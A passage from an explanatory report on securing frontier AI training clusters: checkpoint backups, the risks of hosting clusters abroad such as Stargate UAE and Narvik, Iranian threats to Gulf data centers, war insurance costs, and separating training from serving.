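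1 − 0.95²³ ≈ 69%

Over a 100-day run, it would be about 28%. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses and to split their runs across sites only when they can't get enough power at one.

### What backups save

A developer with only one site can protect its progress by keeping checkpoints elsewhere, as some Amazon customers in the Gulf did by keeping copies in other regions. It would still need chips to resume the run. A checkpoint that can restart a run is larger than the finished model because it also records the state of training. At a common 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint for a trillion-weight model takes up 12 terabytes. Sending that at 10 megabits per second would take 111 days, so a developer that strictly limits how fast data can leave its site would have to move backups on encrypted drives.

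One delivery a day would probably be enough. If an attack destroyed the site, the developer would lose about a day of training, plus any work done while the last drive was on its way. The earlier estimate for a campus like Abilene was $17 million a day, so this loss would be small compared with the $3.1 billion that a six-month stoppage would waste.

Each backup is another copy that could be stolen. If a backup site had the same 5% yearly risk of theft as the cluster, the risk of a theft from at least one of them would be 9.8% a year. With a small vault that had a 0.5% risk, it would be only 5.5%. A vault can be much safer than a cluster because it needs no network connection and few visitors.

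The developer should keep the decryption key away from the backup drives, so that a thief needs both. But if the only key is at the cluster, an attack there could make the backup useless. Dividing the key among three custodians so that any two can rebuild it protects against both problems, unless two of them collude or lose their parts.

Deleting old checkpoints leaves fewer copies to guard, but it can also destroy the evidence of tampering and the means to undo it. If a saboteur altered a model a month ago, a developer that keeps only the past week's checkpoints has no clean version left. Hourly checkpoints over a 100-day run would produce 2,400 copies. Keeping one a week in the vault would leave about 14, which are much easier to guard. If someone tampered with the model, the developer could restart from the last clean weekly checkpoint and would have to repeat at most a week of training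 from before the tampering, plus everything after it.

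## What changes when a cluster is built abroad?

A cluster abroad depends on a second government, whose laws, spies and enemies affect its security. In a stable allied country, the added risk may be modest. In the Gulf, where Iran has struck data centers and threatened the largest planned AI campus, the added risk is hard to justify for a main training site. A developer can train at home and only serve models abroad, but those models are then exposed in both places.

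### Four added risks

In its August 2026 paper, Brookings identifies four risks of putting frontier AI data centers overseas:

| Risk | What could happen | Why it is worse abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled access | The host government orders the operator to disclose data or change how the site runs | The order may be lawful there |
| Espionage | Agents of the host or of another state copy weights or secrets | The home country's spy-catchers have little power there |
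| Leverage | The host uses the cluster as a bargaining chip in a dispute | The owner can't move the cluster |
| Physical danger | An enemy of the host or its allies attacks the site | The home government may be unable to protect it |

The paper is the first in a planned series and doesn't estimate how likely any of these are. Brookings expects the answer to vary with the host, the operator and the type of work. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments let companies build.

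### When the intruder has a warrant

A cluster's guards can stop a thief but can't lawfully stop the host country's police from carrying out a valid order. Calculating whether the site can detect an intruder and delay them until a response force arrives doesn't help in this case, because the response force may be working for the intruder.

Democracies have these powers too. According to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. That September, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, but suspended the order in November. Neither case involved model weights, but a government could try to use similar powers against an AI developer.

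A developer can keep the decryption keys in its home country and send them to the foreign site only when the machines start. Police who seized a switched-off machine would then get nothing useful. A running machine is harder to protect, because its chips have to work on decrypted weights. The developer could shut the machines down when the police arrive, but local law might treat that as obstruction.

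A treaty could limit the host country's legal powers. Estonia keeps backups of government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the servers protections similar to an embassy's. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would allow foreign governments and some companies to keep data there under foreign law. Such arrangements bind the host's courts and police more reliably than its intelligence service, which might not ask a court for permission.

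### Spies in the host country

Abroad, the FBI needs the host's help to investigate a suspected spy, and the suspect may work for the host.

The UAE has hired skilled hackers before. In 2021, three former members of the US intelligence community or military agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over their hacking work for an Emirati company. The UAE could probably make a serious attempt to steal from OpenAI, though this doesn't show that it would, and the two have close business ties.

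American officials have worried more about China. DW cites a report that the UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023, but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) still describes concern in Washington about the UAE's wider relationship with China and reported links between the Chinese company Huawei and G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the campus project.

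Vetting staff could also be difficult. Only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied there, according to an estimate cited by Just Security, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. An employer in Abu Dhabi would therefore have to check records from many countries, some of which would not cooperate.

The US government has given up some of its control. Its earlier export licenses for chips came with security and reporting requirements, but in July 2026 it stopped requiring licenses for many buyers in the UAE. Just Security warns that the government now has less visibility and less legal authority to protect model weights there.

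Just Security also objected that Chinese companies could now rent those chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since dealt with much of this problem by requiring a license for chips in any foreign data center that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, with an exception for systems that recommend products or posts. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It controls who may use the chips but does little to protect an American model running on them.

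### Who has leverage over whom?

President Trump announced AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. The UAE planned a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt cluster, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building that cluster, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

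The chips came slowly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved enough of them for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The July 2026 rule then removed the license requirement for the Emirati government and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule also covers G42 and its subsidiary Core42, but only until April 6, 2027. G42 will have to apply again if it isn't mostly American-owned by then, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised it will be.

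The United States can therefore pressure the UAE by refusing to send more chips. This leverage weakens as chips arrive, because the United States can't easily take back those already in Abu Dhabi.

The UAE has leverage because it controls the land, the permits and the electricity. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. A developer at the campus would have G42 as its landlord, so the government might be able to pressure the developer without issuing a formal order.

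For now, the cluster is too small to give the UAE much leverage over American AI. Its first 200 megawatts are only about a quarter of the IT power at Abilene. A five-gigawatt campus would give it more. Brookings compares heavy reliance on foreign clusters to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and warns that the United States could make new promises to defend those clusters.

Money may provide leverage sooner. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in Abu Dhabi, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A large investor can put pressure on a developer wherever the developer's clusters are, so keeping them all in the United States wouldn't remove this risk.

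### Iran's threats and the revised plan

In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It included a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted.

Iran attacked its Gulf neighbors in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes, so the danger to American data centers in the UAE came partly from a decision made in Washington. A site in a friendly country can therefore be at risk even if that country has no quarrel with its neighbors.

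A ceasefire collapsed in July, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again, according to Just Security. In October, Iran's security chief again threatened Gulf data centers and this time included the undersea cables that connect them, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Losing the cables would cut a site off from distant customers, but it could still serve local ones.

In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan. It would probably build a network of data centers around the country instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and some underground buildings. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

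Spreading out the sites would make it harder to disable all of them in one attack, but it would help less against a long campaign. Even the most distant part of the UAE is only about 450 kilometers from Iran's coast, and Ukraine has hit data centers hundreds of kilometers inside Russia. Brookings doubts that hardening and air defense can reliably stop repeated attacks by large numbers of cheap drones.

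| Item | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | Two buildings finished and entering commissioning |
| Rest of the first gigawatt | Preparations for the next phase starting; Epoch AI projects completion in 2028 |
| Other four gigawatts | Likely to go to several sites; no final plan reported by September 2026 |
| Chips for the UAE | License-free for approved buyers since July 2026 |
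| Chips for Saudi Arabia | Still need US licenses; some arrived in December 2025 |
| Iran's threats | Repeated in October 2026, if fighting resumes |

The construction status comes from Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings and their equipment cost $7.6 billion, so the UAE and its partners already have a lot to lose.

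### What war insurance costs

Before the war, $100 million of cover against war and terrorism in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year. By April 2026 it cost $5 million, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon cited in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026).

Just Security assumed a much lower price of 0.5% in its comparison of data center costs. It also assumed a six-month delay and a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding the computing equipment. Even so, it found that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Applied to Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster with an expected cost of $30 billion, the three prices would mean:

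| Price | Share of value per year | Cost for $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 0.25% | $75 million |
| Just Security's assumption | 0.5% | $150 million |
| April 2026 | 5% | $1.5 billion |

The last figure is only an illustration, because prices may have changed since April and no insurer was offering to cover the whole project. Before the war, the most coverage a developer could buy for one property was about $3 billion, a tenth of the expected cost of Stargate UAE.

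Insurers also have to consider how many of their customers could suffer losses in the same war. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Howden found such risks building up in ways that separate policies don't capture. Risks are also concentrated in the United States, where 20 locations accounted for about 80% of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hailstorms over ten years. Unlike a storm, however, an attacker who misses a site's cooling system may deliberately strike the site again.

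An insurance payout would cover new chips and transformers, but the developer would still lose months waiting for them.

### Why build abroad anyway?

According to a Morgan Stanley analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*, builders came to the Gulf for its plentiful power, available capital, helpful regulators and close ties to the United States. In the United States, grid connections are slow, equipment and skilled labor can be scarce, and some counties have stopped approving data centers.

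The UAE's speed advantage was small even before the war. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months there and 24 in the United States. A six-month delay would raise the UAE figure to 28 months, making the United States faster for a developer that could get power there.

Power and money are stronger arguments. The Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf's basic advantages have survived the war, and counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. An analyst quoted by The National (2026) points out that Ukraine doubled its data center capacity while under heavy attack. This shows that building in a war zone is possible, but it is weaker support for putting a $30 billion training cluster in one, because many small sites can survive the loss of a few, while a cluster concentrates the investment in one place.

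The diplomatic argument for building abroad is that a country that depends on American AI is less likely to turn to China. The UAE's promises in 2025 support this, although Just Security found no new concession on China in return for the July rule. A government that accepts this argument might still get most of the diplomatic benefit from data centers that only serve models rather than train them.

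Some governments and banks want their data to stay in their own country, which is a better reason to build there than being close to users. Brookings notes that proximity can improve performance and reduce the cost of carrying data, but a signal covers the 11,000 kilometers from Virginia to Abu Dhabi in about 55 milliseconds, a delay few users of a language model would notice.

### Would Norway be safer?

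An allied host outside a war zone avoids some of these problems. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a project near Narvik, in northern Norway, with the data center company Nscale and the industrial group Aker. The first phase was to have 230 megawatts, slightly more than the first two buildings of Stargate UAE. The region has cheap hydropower, and its cold climate makes cooling easier.

| Risk | Abu Dhabi | Narvik |
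|---|---|---|
| Compelled access | The national security adviser controls the landlord | Surveillance powers exist, with independent courts to limit them |
| Espionage | Concern about the host and about China | Mostly concern about Russia and China |
| Leverage | Host supplies land, power and possibly capital | Host controls permits and power |
| Physical danger | Iran has attacked the country and named the site | No war; Russia is less than 500 kilometers away |

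Norway's government also has considerable power over companies. A 2020 law lets the country's military intelligence service collect communications that cross the border and search them with a court's approval. In 2021, the government blocked the sale of an engine maker to a Russian-controlled company on security grounds. A developer in Norway would still be subject to Norwegian law, though it would have a much better chance of challenging an order in court.

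Norway is not free of spies either. In October 2022, its police arrested a man who had been working as a researcher at the university in Tromsø under a Brazilian identity, and later identified him as a Russian intelligence officer. But Norwegian and American agencies work closely together, so a developer could expect help from both.

Narvik is safer than Abu Dhabi because Norway belongs to NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Distance does not protect it, since Russian missiles and long-range drones could reach it. The United States has named the UAE a "Major Defense Partner", but the two countries have no comparable treaty. If Russia and NATO went to war, Narvik could become as dangerous as Abu Dhabi.

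### Training at home and service abroad

Brookings argues that the useful question is which kinds of work can go to which countries. One answer is to keep training and secret research at home and use foreign sites to serve ordinary customers.

Using the foreign site only to serve models protects the training run well. If an attack or a dispute shut down the site, the developer would lose some customers, but training would continue. It also helps protect algorithmic secrets, because the training code, training data and researchers don't have to be there.

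It doesn't protect the weights, because a site that serves a model must have a complete copy. Suppose that the yearly chance of a theft is 5% at home and 10% abroad, and that an attack disables the home site with a 5% chance and the foreign one with a 20% chance. These figures are invented, and the events are independent:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the best model | Chance that an attack stops training |
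|---|---|---|
| Train and serve abroad | 10% | 20% |
| Train at home, serve the best model abroad | 14.5% | 5% |
| Train at home, serve only older models abroad | 5% | 5% |

The second arrangement exposes the best model more than building everything abroad would, because thieves can try both places:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

The developer gets the full benefit only if it also keeps its best models at home. Foreign customers could still use them over a cable, with a round-trip delay of about a tenth of a second. The foreign site would hold older or smaller models, ideally ones that competitors can already match. A thief would gain less from stealing those, although a stolen model could still be dangerous, for example if it were good at hacking.

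The boundary between training and service is also not always clear, because a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning use the machines in much the same way as answering customers does. A developer short of power at home would be tempted to run those attempts abroad, which would require sending the newest weights there too. Brookings counts running models for research as part of frontier development, so a rule based on its categories would keep this work at home.

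Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. The same chips can train and serve models, and a data center looks the same from outside in either case. The US government could once have made the division between training and serving a condition of each export license. For the buyers it exempted from licensing in July, it would now need a new rule or an agreement with the companies.
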